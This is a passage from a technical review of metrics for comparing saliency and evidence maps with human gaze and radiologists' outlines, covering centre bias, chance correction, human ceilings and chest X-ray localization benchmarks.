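| Human map with a quarter of its salient pixels deleted | 0.85 | 2.66 | 0.85 | 0.78 | 2.55 |
| One person's gaze, scored against everyone else's | 0.53 | 1.65 | 0.80 | 0.38 | 6.19 |
| Gaze from a different photograph | 0.20 | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.34 | 6.12 |
| Uniform map | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 2.09 |

The uniform map scores best of the four on KL, ahead of even the slightly damaged human map, but worst on every other score in the table. It does well on KL because it has no areas where the value is zero, which KL treats as predictions that nobody will look there. One person's gaze leaves much of the image empty, so a human map has many such areas.

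Deleting pixels also shows how steeply each score falls. Bylinskii and colleagues expressed the loss as a percentage of the distance between the best achievable score and chance:

| Salient pixels deleted | Earth mover's distance | Pearson | NSS | AUC-Judd | SIM | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 2% | 15% | 19% | 17% | 33% | 122% |
| 75% | 17% | 50% | 52% | 60% | 82% | 391% |

The deleted pixels are scattered, so nearby pixels can supply the missing value and earth mover's distance barely changes. It rises much more when a whole region is missing and the nearest evidence is far away.

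Bylinskii and colleagues ranked the benchmark's models on each score. The rankings on Pearson, NSS, AUC-Judd, SIM and earth mover's distance had pairwise correlations of 0.76 to 0.98. The rankings on KL and information gain were similar to each other but much less similar to the rest. They trace most of the disagreement to properties that have little to do with finding the right places: whether a map contains zeros, how blurred it is, how its values are scaled and whether it favours the centre. The scores agreed much better for models tuned for blur, scale and the centre.

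*What Do Different Evaluation Metrics Tell Us About Saliency Models?* recommends reporting either Pearson or NSS for benchmarks like the MIT Saliency Benchmark, and KL or information gain for models that output probabilities. This advice suits gaze prediction, but neither Pearson nor NSS is enough to support a claim about how narrowly a classifier concentrates its evidence, because both give a sharp map and a flattened copy of it the same score.

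### One model with a different map for each score

Kümmerer, Wallis and Bethge (2017), in *Saliency Benchmarking Made Easy*, argue that the disagreement comes from asking a single map to do well on every score. They define a saliency model as a probability forecast, giving the chance that a fixation will land on each pixel. From that forecast, they work out which map should get the highest expected score:

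- For NSS and information gain, it is the forecast itself.
- For AUC, it is the forecast or any map with the same order of values.
- For Pearson and KL, it is the forecast blurred in the same way as the human map. This is only approximate for Pearson.
- For SIM, there is no general formula, so a computer searches for the best map. It is usually a little sparser than the blurred forecast.
- For shuffled AUC, it is the forecast divided by the general tendency to look near the centre.

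A simulation by Kümmerer and colleagues shows how much the choice of map can matter, even when the forecast is perfect. They invented a fixation distribution, drew 1,000 sets of 100 fixations from it and scored maps made from the true distribution. The map designed for AUC and the map designed for Pearson correlation had similar AUCs (0.897 and 0.892), but their Pearson correlations were 0.675 and 0.939.

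The team then compared six real saliency models on 1,003 photographs viewed by 15 people. The models' rankings differed from score to score when the team used their original maps. When it used a map suited to each score, DeepGaze II came first on all seven scores, and the other five models stayed in almost the same order.

The two best models show what happens without this step. The table compares the unblurred forecasts with the maps designed for each score:

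| Score | SalGAN, forecast | DeepGaze II, forecast | SalGAN, suitable map | DeepGaze II, suitable map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.870 | **0.884** | 0.870 | **0.884** |
| NSS | 2.22 | **2.49** | 2.22 | **2.49** |
| Pearson | **0.749** | 0.733 | 0.765 | **0.807** |
| SIM | **0.644** | 0.634 | 0.655 | **0.685** |
| KL (lower is better) | **0.483** | 0.489 | 0.463 | **0.386** |

With the forecasts, SalGAN leads on three scores and DeepGaze II on two. For Pearson and KL, the two kinds of map differ only in blur, so blur alone reverses the ranking.

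Some disagreement remained even with suitable maps. Of two older models, eDN scored higher than BMS on six scores, but BMS led by 0.0004 on SIM. The gap is too small to matter, but it means Kümmerer and colleagues' statement that all the rankings agree is not quite exact. The method also assumes that the forecast is accurate. For the weakest model, AIM, blurring improved a poor forecast, so the blurred map had a higher NSS (1.52) than the forecast that should have been best (1.50).

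### Why the remedy is harder to apply to evidence maps

An evidence map shows each pixel's measured influence on the model's output and does not forecast where people will look. People may still look at a pixel with a value of zero, which means only that it had no measured influence. A negative value marks evidence against the class and has no equivalent in a probability map. An evidence map therefore has no underlying gaze forecast from which to derive the best map for each score.

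Researchers could try to convert an evidence map into a forecast of where people look. Kümmerer and colleagues had to do this for five of their six saliency models because those models' maps were not probabilities. For each model, they fitted an order-preserving curve and a weighting for distance from the centre, using gaze data from the same photographs they tested the models on. That is reasonable for models built to predict gaze, but for a classifier, the fitted weighting would add information about people that the classifier never had, which would raise the agreement score.

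The fitted curve could also hide a real difference. Suppose a classifier spreads its evidence almost evenly over an image while people look mainly at one object. If the object has slightly higher values than the background, a steep enough curve will turn the classifier's map into a sharp peak on the object. A score computed on the converted map would measure how well the classifier's evidence predicts gaze, but not whether the classifier relies on the object as heavily as people do.

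A safer remedy is to match only the blur of the two maps, choose the amount of blur on separate images, and report the scores with and without it. This reduces one source of disagreement without adding a preference for the centre or changing the contrast of the model's map to fit human data.

### Blur and resolution

Blurring both maps before comparing them gives credit for near misses. In the ten-cell example, suppose each cell in the human map and the model's map keeps half its value and passes a quarter to each neighbour. Without blurring, the Pearson correlation is 0.38 whether the second peak is one or two cells away from where people looked. Blurring raises it to 0.64 when the peak is one cell away and lowers it to 0.11 when the peak is two cells away.

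Gaze maps are usually blurred by about one degree of visual angle, which was 35 pixels in the MIT benchmark. The blur allows for errors in the eye tracker and for the small area that people see clearly around each fixation. Bylinskii and colleagues found that SIM is the score most sensitive to a mismatch in blur. A peak in exactly the right place gets the highest SIM only if it is as wide as the human peak.

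Researchers sometimes choose how much to blur the model's map as well as the human one. Wang and Vallejo (2026), in *Comparing Human Gaze and Vision-Language Model Attention in Safety-Relevant Environments*, showed 33 scenes to ten people and asked several AI models to list the points where people would look. They blurred the human gaze by 30 pixels and GPT-4o's points by 60. Gemini Pro scored best on Pearson, NSS and AUC-Judd, and GPT-4o scored best on KL. Because KL favours maps without empty areas, a different blur might change GPT-4o's lead. Repeating the comparison at several blur widths would test this. The models' maps are their stated predictions of human gaze, so they don't show what evidence the models used.

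Christian and colleagues ran such a test on four image-captioning models, each combining one of two image encoders with one of two text decoders. They blurred each model's attention map by eleven different amounts, used separate images to choose the best amount, and computed the Spearman correlation with each participant's gaze. When scores were expressed as a percentage of the agreement between people, blurring raised every model's score by 3.5 to 14.4 percentage points but did not change the models' order.

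Blur changed the gaps between the models. On a task that asked for a general description of the scene, the two best models scored 89.0% and 82.5% of the human level without blur, and 92.8% and 91.7% with it, so the gap shrank from 6.5 points to 1.1. These two models had the same decoder but different image encoders, so most of the apparent advantage of one encoder over the other disappeared. For the two models with the other decoder, the gap between encoders grew from 13.5 points to 20.8.

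Low resolution removes detail from a heat map, as blurring does. In Stefani and colleagues' study, the convolutional network's maps had 14 × 14 cells, each covering 32 × 32 pixels, while the transformer's had 28 × 28 cells, each covering 16 × 16 pixels. Enlarging both maps to full size smooths over the cells but does not restore the missing detail. A difference in score between the two networks may therefore partly reflect the difference in resolution. Reducing the transformer's maps to 14 × 14 cells before scoring would show how much.

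The way a map is stored can also change its AUC. AUC depends only on the order of the map's values, and an ordinary 8-bit image loses some of that order because it has only 256 levels, so many different low values become the same. Kümmerer and colleagues found that saving DeepGaze II's prediction as an 8-bit image lowered its AUC by 0.004. Spreading the values evenly over the available levels first reduced the loss to 0.00004.

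The number of fixations limits some scores even for a perfect model. In another simulation by Kümmerer and colleagues, the best possible map had an average SIM of 0.09 when each human map came from one fixation, 0.39 with ten, 0.76 with 100 and 0.92 with 1,000. A SIM of 0.39 could therefore be excellent in a study with few viewers but poor in one with many.

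## Chance, class imbalance, centre bias and the human ceiling

To interpret a model's agreement score, researchers need to compare it with the score of a map that contains no information about the image and with the score people reach against each other. The first depends on the size and position of the human reference, and the second depends on how researchers compare the people.

### When most of the image is background

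Suppose an image has 10,000 pixels and the human reference covers 100 of them. A model's region covers 80 of those 100 pixels and 5% of the background, which is another 495, so it covers 575 pixels in all.

| Score | This region | Blank map |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel accuracy | (80 + 9,405) / 10,000 = 0.95 | 9,900 / 10,000 = 0.99 |
| Recall | 80 / 100 = 0.80 | 0 |
| Precision | 80 / 575 = 0.14 | undefined |
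| Dice | 160 / 675 = 0.24 | 0 |
| IoU | 80 / 595 = 0.13 | 0 |

Pixel accuracy is the share of pixels on which the map and the reference agree. It ranks the blank map first because nearly all the pixels are background. *From Formulas to Protocols* (2026) points out that pixel accuracy equals 1 minus the mean absolute error for yes/no maps, so a study that reports the error has the same problem.

The area under a ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve, which is the basis of AUC-Judd, can also be misleadingly high. The region above has a recall of 0.80 and a false-alarm rate (the fraction of the background it marks) of 0.05, which gives an area of 0.875. The false-alarm rate is low because the 495 false alarms are a small share of the 9,900 background pixels.

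A precision-recall curve replaces the false-alarm rate with precision, which is only 0.14 here, so about six of every seven marked pixels are wrong. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015) explain in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* that the two curves also have different chance levels. A random map always has an ROC area of 0.5, but its precision-recall area equals the fraction of the image that the reference covers, which is 0.01 in this example. A precision of 0.14 is low in absolute terms but 14 times the chance level.

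Reinke and colleagues list the ROC area among the scores that can hide many false alarms. They show that the Matthews correlation, the Pearson correlation between two yes/no maps, reveals these false alarms. The Matthews correlation for this region is 0.32.

Precision-recall curves are not always the better choice, however. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, prove that the two areas differ in which mistakes they count most. Suppose a map puts ten cells in order, and the two reference cells come second and ninth. Moving either of them up one place raises the ROC area by the same amount, but average precision, a common estimate of the precision-recall area, rises far more for the first:

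| Places of the two reference cells | ROC area | Average precision |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 9 | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| 1 and 9 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| 2 and 8 | 0.56 | 0.38 |

The precision-recall area therefore suits claims about a model's strongest evidence, while the ROC area suits claims about the ranking across the whole map. *Resolving power* (2023) notes that the two areas rank a pair of models the same way if one model's curve is always above the other's, but can disagree if the curves cross. It also warns that precision-recall curves are imprecise when positives are rare, as they are with small references.

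Scores from different datasets are hard to compare because the size of the reference changes them even when a map separates evidence from background equally well. If recall stays at 0.80 and the false-alarm rate at 5%, the scores are:

| Reference's share of the image | ROC area | Precision | Dice | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.875 | 0.14 | 0.24 | 0.13 |
| 10% | 0.875 | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.55 |
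| 30% | 0.875 | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.72 |

A model with an IoU of 0.55 on photographs of large animals may be no better at finding the evidence than one with an IoU of 0.13 on small lesions.

### The score of a randomly placed region

Let s be the fraction of the image that the model's region covers, and h the fraction that the human reference covers. Suppose the region can land anywhere with equal probability, and any part that passes one edge reappears at the opposite edge. Each of its pixels then has probability h of landing on the reference, so the region's expected precision is h. This probability doesn't depend on the pixel's value, so the expected inside share of a randomly placed map is also h.

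The expected shared area is s × h of the image. Putting it into the formula for IoU gives:

expected IoU ≈ sh / (s + h − sh)

For the 575-pixel region, s is 0.0575 and h is 0.01, so the expected IoU is about 0.009. The region's actual IoU of 0.13 is about 16 times as high.

The formula is approximate because the average of a ratio differs from the ratio of the averages. For two 10 × 10 squares in a 100 × 100 image, the formula gives 0.0050, while averaging over every possible position gives 0.0066. A few positions with a large overlap pull the true average up.

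Chance also depends on where the reference lies, because real regions do not wrap around the edges of the image. Suppose the same image has a 20 × 20 reference, the model's box is 40 × 40, and a box counts as correct if its IoU with the reference is at least 0.1. A box placed at random within the image is correct about 44% of the time if the reference is in the middle, but only about 2% if it is in a corner.

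### Correcting a score for chance

The usual correction rescales a score so that chance is 0 and the best possible score is 1:

corrected score = (score − chance) / (best − chance)

Cohen's kappa applies this correction to pixel accuracy, and *Optimized imaging prefiltering for enhanced image segmentation* (2025) uses it to judge segmentations. In the 10,000-pixel example, the region and the reference would by chance both mark a pixel with probability 0.0575 × 0.01 and both leave it unmarked with probability 0.9425 × 0.99, which gives an expected accuracy of 0.934. The region's kappa is therefore (0.949 − 0.934) / (1 − 0.934), or 0.22, and the blank map's is 0.

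Kappa corrects for the agreement expected if the map and the person each marked a fixed number of pixels independently, with every location equally likely. Objects and evidence maps both tend to lie near the middle of an image, so chance agreement is often higher than this, and kappa then overstates how far agreement exceeds chance. Kappa also depends on how much background the image includes. Cropping the example to 1,000 pixels without cutting into either region would lower kappa from 0.22 to 0.08 but leave IoU at 0.13.

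Some researchers divide by chance instead of subtracting it. For the three reference sizes above, the two corrections of precision move in opposite directions:

| Reference's share of the image | Precision | Precision / chance | (Precision − chance) / (1 − chance) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.14 | 13.9 | 0.13 |
| 10% | 0.64 | 6.4 | 0.60 |
| 30% | 0.87 | 2.9 | 0.82 |

Agreement is best on the dataset with the smallest references under the first correction and worst there under the second, although recall and the false-alarm rate are the same across the datasets. Either correction can show that a map does better than a random one, but neither makes scores comparable across datasets with different reference sizes.

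### Centre bias and three ways to control for it

People tend to look near the middle of an image. *Debiasing Central Fixation Confounds Reveals a Peripheral "Sweet Spot" for Human-like Scanpaths* (Pan, Yonekura and Kuniyoshi, 2026) lists the proposed reasons: photographers put their subject in the middle, experiments present images in ways that favour the middle, the eyes have physical limits, and people learn where informative things usually are. A map that only marks the centre can therefore agree well with human gaze without using the image. In Bylinskii and colleagues' benchmark, such a map had an AUC-Judd of 0.78, almost as high as the 0.80 for one person's gaze compared with everyone else's. On histogram intersection (SIM), the centre map scored 0.45, higher than the 0.38 for one person's gaze.

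The simplest control is a centre-prior baseline, a centre map scored in the same way as the model and reported alongside it. *Modeling Saliency Dataset Bias* (2025) usually builds this map by smoothing the fixations from a whole dataset and adding a small uniform component. For datasets with few images, it also considers a plain bell-shaped blob. The map should exclude gaze data from the image under test, as Christian and colleagues did by averaging gaze over the other 199 images. On one of their two tasks, this average reached 94% of the human ceiling.

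Whether a model beats a centre baseline can depend on the metric. Pan and colleagues tested a classifier that sees one small patch at a time and chooses where to look next. A policy of always looking at the centre scored 1.15 on normalised scanpath saliency (NSS), compared with 0.29 to 0.44 for the trained versions in their summary. On AUC, the trained versions matched or slightly exceeded the centre policy, scoring 0.65 to 0.69 against its 0.65.

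The team proposed a combined score that subtracts the centre policy's result and adds a bonus of up to 0.1 for human-like eye movements. The best version scored 0.029, which is less than the maximum bonus, so the total alone does not show that the model chose better locations than the centre policy.

Ordinary AUC compares fixated pixels with other pixels from anywhere in the image. A second control, shuffled AUC, compares them instead with places where people looked in other images. Those places are mostly central, so a centre map loses its advantage.

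Suppose an image is a row of ten cells. People looked at cells 5 and 8 in this image, and at cells 3, 5, 6 and 8 in other images. A centre map with the values 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 has an ordinary AUC of 0.75 and a shuffled AUC of 0.50, which is chance. A map that marks exactly cells 5 and 8 has an ordinary AUC of 1.00 but a shuffled AUC of 0.75, because some of the fixations from other images fall in the same two cells. The highest achievable shuffled AUC can therefore be well below 1. Bylinskii and colleagues estimate it at 0.81 for their photographs.

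Sirotkina (2026), in *Human versus Computer Vision*, shows how much this can change a ranking. Webcams recorded 2,993 US adults as they looked at 83 news images, and Sirotkina scored six models that predict gaze:

| Map | AUC | Shuffled AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Gaze of other viewers | 0.735 | 0.547 |
| Centre map | 0.715 | 0.502 |
| DeepGazeIIE | 0.692 | 0.534 |
| TranSalNet-Dense | 0.689 | 0.541 |
| TranSalNet-Res | 0.688 | 0.540 |
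| UNISAL | 0.681 | 0.543 |
| Spectral Residual | 0.563 | 0.522 |
| Fine-Grained | 0.549 | 0.513 |

The centre map scores higher than all six models on AUC but lower than all six on shuffled AUC. Among the four deep networks, DeepGazeIIE ranks first on AUC and last on shuffled AUC, and UNISAL does the reverse, though the gaps between them are only about 0.01. Webcams measure gaze coarsely, but the centre map also led among the tenth of viewers with the most precise recordings. On a laboratory dataset of natural scenes, it scored 0.828 and the deep networks scored 0.878 to 0.905, but three of those four networks had trained on that dataset.

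Partial correlation, the third control, removes the part of the agreement that both maps share with the centre map. If the correlation is r between model and person, a between model and centre map, and b between person and centre map, then:

partial correlation = (r − ab) / √((1 − a²)(1 − b²))

Suppose two models both have a correlation of 0.30 with human gaze, and gaze has a correlation of 0.50 with the centre map. If the first model's correlation with the centre map is also 0.50, its partial correlation with gaze, controlling for the centre map, is 0.05 / 0.75 = 0.07. If the second model's is 0.10, its partial correlation is 0.29. The raw scores are equal, but only the second model predicts much of the gaze pattern specific to each image. This correction depends on a good estimate of the centre map, since a noisy one removes too little of the centre bias.

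### Position nulls

The controls above suit continuous maps and gaze. For boxes and regions, Qiu uses a position null, which keeps the size of the model's own box and changes only its position. Qiu adapted the idea from research on photographs and used three versions:

- A shifted box, moved away from where the model put it.
- A random box, placed anywhere in the image.
- A centred box, fixed in the middle of the image.

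For each type of finding, Qiu compares the model with the highest-scoring null. The comparison is paired because the model's box and the null's box are scored against the same reference. Only images on which one succeeds and the other fails can show a difference between them. If the model alone succeeds on 12 images and the null alone on 3, an exact test gives p = 0.035.

Picking the strongest null after seeing the results makes the test strict. In Qiu's simulations of a model with no real ability, the test wrongly favoured the model about 0.1% of the time, compared with 2% when the null was chosen in advance.

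A position null removes the credit a model gets for drawing a large box or marking the middle of the image. It can't be used to test a model when the references are so large and central that a centred box always succeeds, as happened for enlarged hearts in one of Qiu's comparisons.

It also does not remove all undeserved credit. Fluid around the lungs tends to collect at the bottom of the chest, so a model that always marked that area could beat all three nulls without locating the fluid in any particular patient. A stricter null would use the region that the same model marked on another image with the same finding. Beating either kind of null is not evidence of faithfulness.

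Comparing two models by how far each beats its own null can also mislead. A model with smaller boxes is compared with smaller null boxes, which succeed less often, so its lead is larger for reasons unrelated to where it attends. Qiu therefore compares the number of findings on which each method beats its null, not the size of the lead.

### When the centre is the right place to look

These corrections can discard real agreement. If a photograph shows a dog in the middle, a person looks at the dog and a classifier uses it, both maps will correctly highlight the centre. Shuffled AUC would compare fixations on the dog with central fixations from other images, so the classifier's map could score close to chance. When the aim is to predict gaze, Bylinskii and colleagues argue, discounting the pull towards the centre completely may be a mistake because it is part of how people view images.

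Models and people can also differ in their centre bias. *Emergent Goal-Directed Attention in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) compared human fixations with points chosen by two families of AI models. People favoured the centre both when searching for an object and when looking freely, but the models did so only when prompted to view freely. A score that removed centre bias could hide this difference.

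Whether to correct for centre bias depends on the claim being tested. If the claim is that the model looks where people look, the raw score is relevant, because people's preference for the centre is part of where they look. The corrected score is better evidence that the model picks out the same things as people in each image, since a shared habit of looking at the centre is not enough to show this. Researchers can also separately score the images whose human reference lies away from the centre. Agreement on those images cannot come from a preference for the centre, so they can be scored without a correction that would penalise a model for finding a central object.

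### The human ceiling

Most agreement scores have a theoretical maximum, but Reinke and colleagues warn that it may be out of reach in practice. Two people never produce identical maps, so researchers often report a model's score as a percentage of a human ceiling. They calculate the ceiling in several ways:

- A pairwise ceiling scores one person's map against another's and averages over pairs.
- A one-against-the-rest ceiling scores one person against the average of everyone else.
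- A split-half ceiling scores the average map of a random half of the participants against that of the other half.
- An expert-against-expert ceiling scores one specialist's outlines against another's.

The same model can get very different percentages from these ceilings, because averaging cancels out individual differences. Christian and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.27 between pairs of people on one task, and 0.24 between their best model and a person, so the model reached 89% of the pairwise ceiling. The table shows what other ceilings would give for 26 people with these two correlations, if each person's map were a shared pattern plus independent individual differences:

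| Ceiling | Model's score | Human score | Percentage |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person against another | 0.24 | 0.27 | 89% |
| One half's average against the other's (model against everyone's average) | 0.44 | 0.83 | 53% |
| Everyone else's average against one person | 0.24 | 0.49 | 49% |
| The shared pattern itself against one person | 0.24 | 0.52 | 46% |

On these assumptions, a model that reproduced the shared pattern perfectly would score 0.52 against one person, which is 192% of the pairwise ceiling. A model that scores close to 100% of that ceiling therefore predicts a person about as well as another person does, which may be far from the best possible prediction.

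The split-half percentage in the table also depends on the number of participants. With 10 people instead of 26, it would be 63%, because smaller groups agree less well with each other. Bylinskii and colleagues avoid this dependence by measuring how well groups of 1 to 19 people predict other groups of the same size, then extrapolating to an unlimited number of people.

Chance must be subtracted from both the model's score and the human ceiling before dividing the first by the second. A model with an AUC of 0.70 appears to reach 88% of a human AUC of 0.80, but chance AUC is 0.5, so the model has covered only 0.20 / 0.30 = 67% of the distance from chance to the ceiling.

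A low ceiling can make weak agreement look strong. In Sirotkina's data, the gaze of other viewers reached a shuffled AUC of only 0.547. UNISAL scored 0.543, which is 91% of the way from chance to that ceiling, but it ranks a fixated place above a comparison place in only 54 of 100 pairs. The model captures most of what other viewers' gaze could predict, but that doesn't show that the model and any one viewer look at the same things. A report should therefore give the raw score and the raw ceiling alongside the percentage.

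Expert-against-expert ceilings can also depend on whose outline is treated as the prediction, because experts differ in how tightly they draw. Qiu compared two groups of radiologists who had outlined the same chest X-rays under the same instructions. One group's outlines typically had 68% of the area of the other's. If a smaller outline lay entirely inside a larger one, precision would be 1.00 with the smaller as the prediction and 0.68 with the larger.

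This choice also affects position nulls. At an IoU of 0.1, the radiologists beat their null on seven of eight findings when the group that drew smaller outlines was the prediction, but on only four when the roles were reversed. Qiu attributes the drop to larger boxes creating larger nulls, which overlap the reference more often by chance. The comparison included only findings that both groups had marked, which makes the radiologists' task easier than the models'.

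## Chest radiographs: conclusions re-examined

*Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2021) concluded that evidence maps locate disease less well than radiologists do. Later chest X-ray studies used other scores, several of them on the same images, so we can check which conclusions depend on the score.

Saporta and colleagues trained convolutional networks on CheXpert, a collection of X-rays from Stanford Hospital, using only labels for whole images. They made saliency maps with seven methods and compared them with two radiologists' outlines of ten kinds of finding. Three other radiologists outlined the same findings and marked the most representative point of each, to provide a human benchmark. The outlines are now public as CheXlocalize, whose test set has 668 X-rays from 500 patients. For each finding, the main comparison used only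 X-rays on which the network had correctly detected it, so a wrong diagnosis did not lower a map's score.

### Overlap and hit rate against radiologists

Grad-CAM on DenseNet-121, a common convolutional network, generally gave the best maps on both IoU and hit rate. Compared with the second group of radiologists, it did as follows:

| | IoU | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| Average shortfall | 26.6% | 29.4% |
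| 95% interval for the shortfall | 18.1–35.0% | 15.0–43.2% |
| Findings on which Grad-CAM was significantly worse | 5 | 7 |
| Findings with no significant difference | 3 | 3 |
| Findings on which Grad-CAM was significantly better | 2 | 0 |

On average, Grad-CAM does worse than radiologists on both IoU and hit rate. The choice of threshold does not explain the IoU result, because Saporta and colleagues got similar results with Otsu's method and with thresholds tuned on separate images. The gap is widest for lung lesions on both scores, with Grad-CAM falling short by 76% on IoU and 66% on hit rate.

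For individual findings, the choice of metric can reverse the conclusion. Grad-CAM had a significantly higher IoU than the radiologists on atelectasis, which is partly collapsed lung tissue. *Beyond Diagnosis* (Gosai, Kavishwar and colleagues, 2025) also lists hit rates by finding, and on atelectasis the radiologists had the higher rate, 0.870 against 0.501 for Grad-CAM. The test set has 177 X-rays with atelectasis, so the gap is far larger than sampling error. On consolidation, where fluid or other material fills the lung's air spaces, Grad-CAM scored higher on both metrics, but the difference was significant only for IoU and not for hit rate (0.738 against 0.510).

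The smaller outlines that Qiu measured in the second group may explain part of this. An outline with the typical 68% of the reference's area cannot have an IoU above 0.68, but its size does not affect the hit rate. IoU therefore probably understates how well the radiologists found the disease.

The metrics can disagree even more on single images. One Grad-CAM map had an IoU of only 0.078 with the outline of a pleural effusion, which is fluid around the lung, but its highest point was inside the outline, so it counted as a hit. In another image, a radiologist's outline had an IoU of 0.682 with the reference, but the point marked as most representative fell outside the reference.

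### How much of the score comes from position

Neither IoU nor hit rate shows how much of a model's score could come from marking the usual place for each disease. Qiu tested this with position nulls, which move the model's box without resizing it. The main data were 984 boxes drawn by radiologists, from ChestX-ray14, a public collection from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). The model's box counted as correct if its IoU with the radiologist's box was at least 0.1. A second criterion required a precision of at least 0.1, meaning that at least 10% of the model's box lay inside the radiologist's.

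Qiu compared CAM, Grad-CAM and a new method called PACE. PACE compares each patch of an X-ray with the same position in 1,000 other X-rays and gives high values to unusual patches. It then multiplies this "anomaly map" by the classifier's CAM map. The table shows on how many findings each method beat its strongest position null, using DenseNet-121:

| Images and criterion | CAM | Grad-CAM | PACE | Radiologists |
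|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChestX-ray14, precision | 2 of 7 | 3 of 7 | 5 of 7 | not available |
| ChestX-ray14, IoU | 2 of 7 | 4 of 7 | 6 of 7 | not available |
| CheXlocalize, precision | 2 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 3 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| CheXlocalize, IoU | 3 of 8 | 3 of 10 | 4 of 9 | 7 of 8 |

The totals differ because Qiu left out any finding on which the null had a near-perfect score. On ChestX-ray14, that was an enlarged heart. The heart is large and near the middle of the chest, so a fixed box and CAM's boxes both met the precision criterion on every image. CAM averaged 0.49 across findings with enlarged heart included and 0.42 across the other seven, on which the nulls averaged about 0.30. Much of CAM's apparent success therefore required no information about where the disease was in a particular patient.

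CAM's remaining lead over the nulls was also uneven across findings, with pleural effusion alone accounting for 46% of it. Results were similar on two other networks, where CAM and Grad-CAM beat their nulls on two to four of the seven findings.

A low score can still reflect information about location. Grad-CAM's boxes met the precision criterion for only 13% of lung nodules, which are small round spots. But in each of three training runs, between 7 and 10 of its boxes succeeded where the null failed, and the null never succeeded where Grad-CAM failed. On CheXlocalize, Grad-CAM's average was much higher, at 0.598, but slightly below the 0.606 average of its nulls.

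The radiologists' results show that the nulls can be beaten, but the size of their lead over CAM and Grad-CAM depends on how the test is set up. With the two groups' roles swapped, radiologists beat the null on four of eight findings under either criterion. If each box surrounds everything marked for a finding, instead of one connected piece, they beat it on five of seven, or four of seven with the groups swapped, while CAM and Grad-CAM each beat it on two of seven. Across the setups, radiologists lead these two methods by one to four findings.

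### Threshold, box size and box rule

CAM and Grad-CAM are closely related, although they have separate columns. Chapagai and colleagues show that, in networks that average the last feature maps and then apply one linear layer, Grad-CAM is CAM with negative values set to zero, apart from a constant factor. Qiu's networks have this design, so any difference between the two methods' boxes should come from how the negative values affect the threshold.

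Suppose a CAM map runs from −10 to 10 and the threshold is halfway through its range, at 0. Setting the negative values to zero changes the range to 0 to 10 and moves the threshold to 5, so fewer pixels pass. In Qiu's data, CAM's typical box was 5.9 times the area of the radiologist's box, and Grad-CAM's was 2.8 times.

Raising the thresholds until all three methods drew boxes of similar size changed the results on ChestX-ray14:

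| Method | Threshold, as a share of the map's range | Typical box area relative to the radiologist's | Correct at IoU ≥ 0.1 | Correct at IoU ≥ 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAM | 50% | 5.9 | 0.527 | 0.141 |
| CAM | 75% | 1.5 | 0.586 | 0.059 |
| Grad-CAM | 50% | 2.8 | 0.569 | 0.123 |
| Grad-CAM | 65% | 1.4 | 0.578 | 0.053 |
| PACE | 50% | 1.4 | 0.636 | 0.097 |

Grad-CAM's lead over CAM at the usual 50% threshold disappears when the boxes are about the same size. Matching box sizes also cuts PACE's lead over CAM at an IoU of 0.1 from 0.108 to 0.050, so about half of that lead came from CAM's oversized boxes. At an IoU of 0.5, PACE ranks last at the 50% threshold but first when the boxes match in size. Its deficit relative to CAM at the usual threshold is only borderline significant, while its lead at matched size is clearer.

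Qiu does not claim that either comparison is the right one. Choosing a threshold for an IoU of 0.5 would require annotated images outside the final test set, and ChestX-ray14 has none.

On CheXlocalize, box size had the opposite effect. PACE's boxes were typically 0.76 times the area of the reference, while CAM's were 3.6 times its area. A box as large as CAM's can reach an IoU of 0.1 just by surrounding the disease. With the usual threshold, PACE was correct 5.6 percentage points less often than CAM. With boxes of similar size, CAM's lead disappeared and PACE was ahead by 1.3 points, but this difference was not significant.

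The rule for drawing the box has a larger effect on PACE. The table gives the share of boxes with an IoU of at least 0.1 on ChestX-ray14, always with a 50% threshold:

| Box drawn around | CAM | Grad-CAM | PACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| The largest connected piece | 0.527 | 0.569 | **0.636** |
| The piece with the map's highest point | 0.522 | **0.561** | 0.420 |
| All pieces | 0.507 | **0.557** | 0.440 |

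PACE goes from first to last under either alternative, and its losses are significant in every training run. Its maps often have several separate bright spots, so a box around all of them is typically 4.7 times as large as a box around the biggest. The ratios for CAM and Grad-CAM are 1.3 and 1.4. Across 13 map methods, fragmentation and sensitivity to the box rule had a rank correlation of 0.90, although many of the methods shared components and were not independent.

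Researchers who used only CAM would have found a difference of about two percentage points between the rules and might have dismissed the choice of rule as unimportant. This is a reason to retest the box rule for each new kind of map.

### Better overlap from a less faithful map

PACE also shows why better agreement with radiologists may reveal little about the classifier. Qiu made occlusion maps on a 16 × 16 grid and correlated them with each method's maps. On DenseNet-121, the average rank correlations were 0.223 for CAM, 0.205 for Grad-CAM and 0.154 for PACE. PACE was also the least faithful on the other two networks and on CheXlocalize.

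This follows from how PACE works. The anomaly map comes from a separate network trained without disease labels, and the classifier does not use it. Multiplying the two maps shifts the evidence towards unusual parts of the X-ray, whether or not they affected the classifier's answer.

The anomaly map does surprisingly well without the classifier's map. At an IoU of 0.1, its average over the eight findings was 0.504, compared with 0.484 for CAM (not a significant difference) and 0.533 for Grad-CAM. A map can therefore score in this range without containing any information about the classifier.

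Deletion tests ranked the three methods differently from one network to another, so they did not settle which was most faithful. The occlusion result is more consistent and fits PACE's design. PACE may help find disease, but its overlap with radiologists' boxes is poor evidence that the classifier used the same regions as the radiologists.

PACE's advantage at localization is also uncertain. Qiu used the same ChestX-ray14 boxes to choose PACE's components, threshold and box rule and to score the method. When Qiu applied PACE unchanged to CheXlocalize, it scored 4.2 percentage points higher than Grad-CAM but 5.6 points lower than CAM.

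### Agreement with radiologists' gaze

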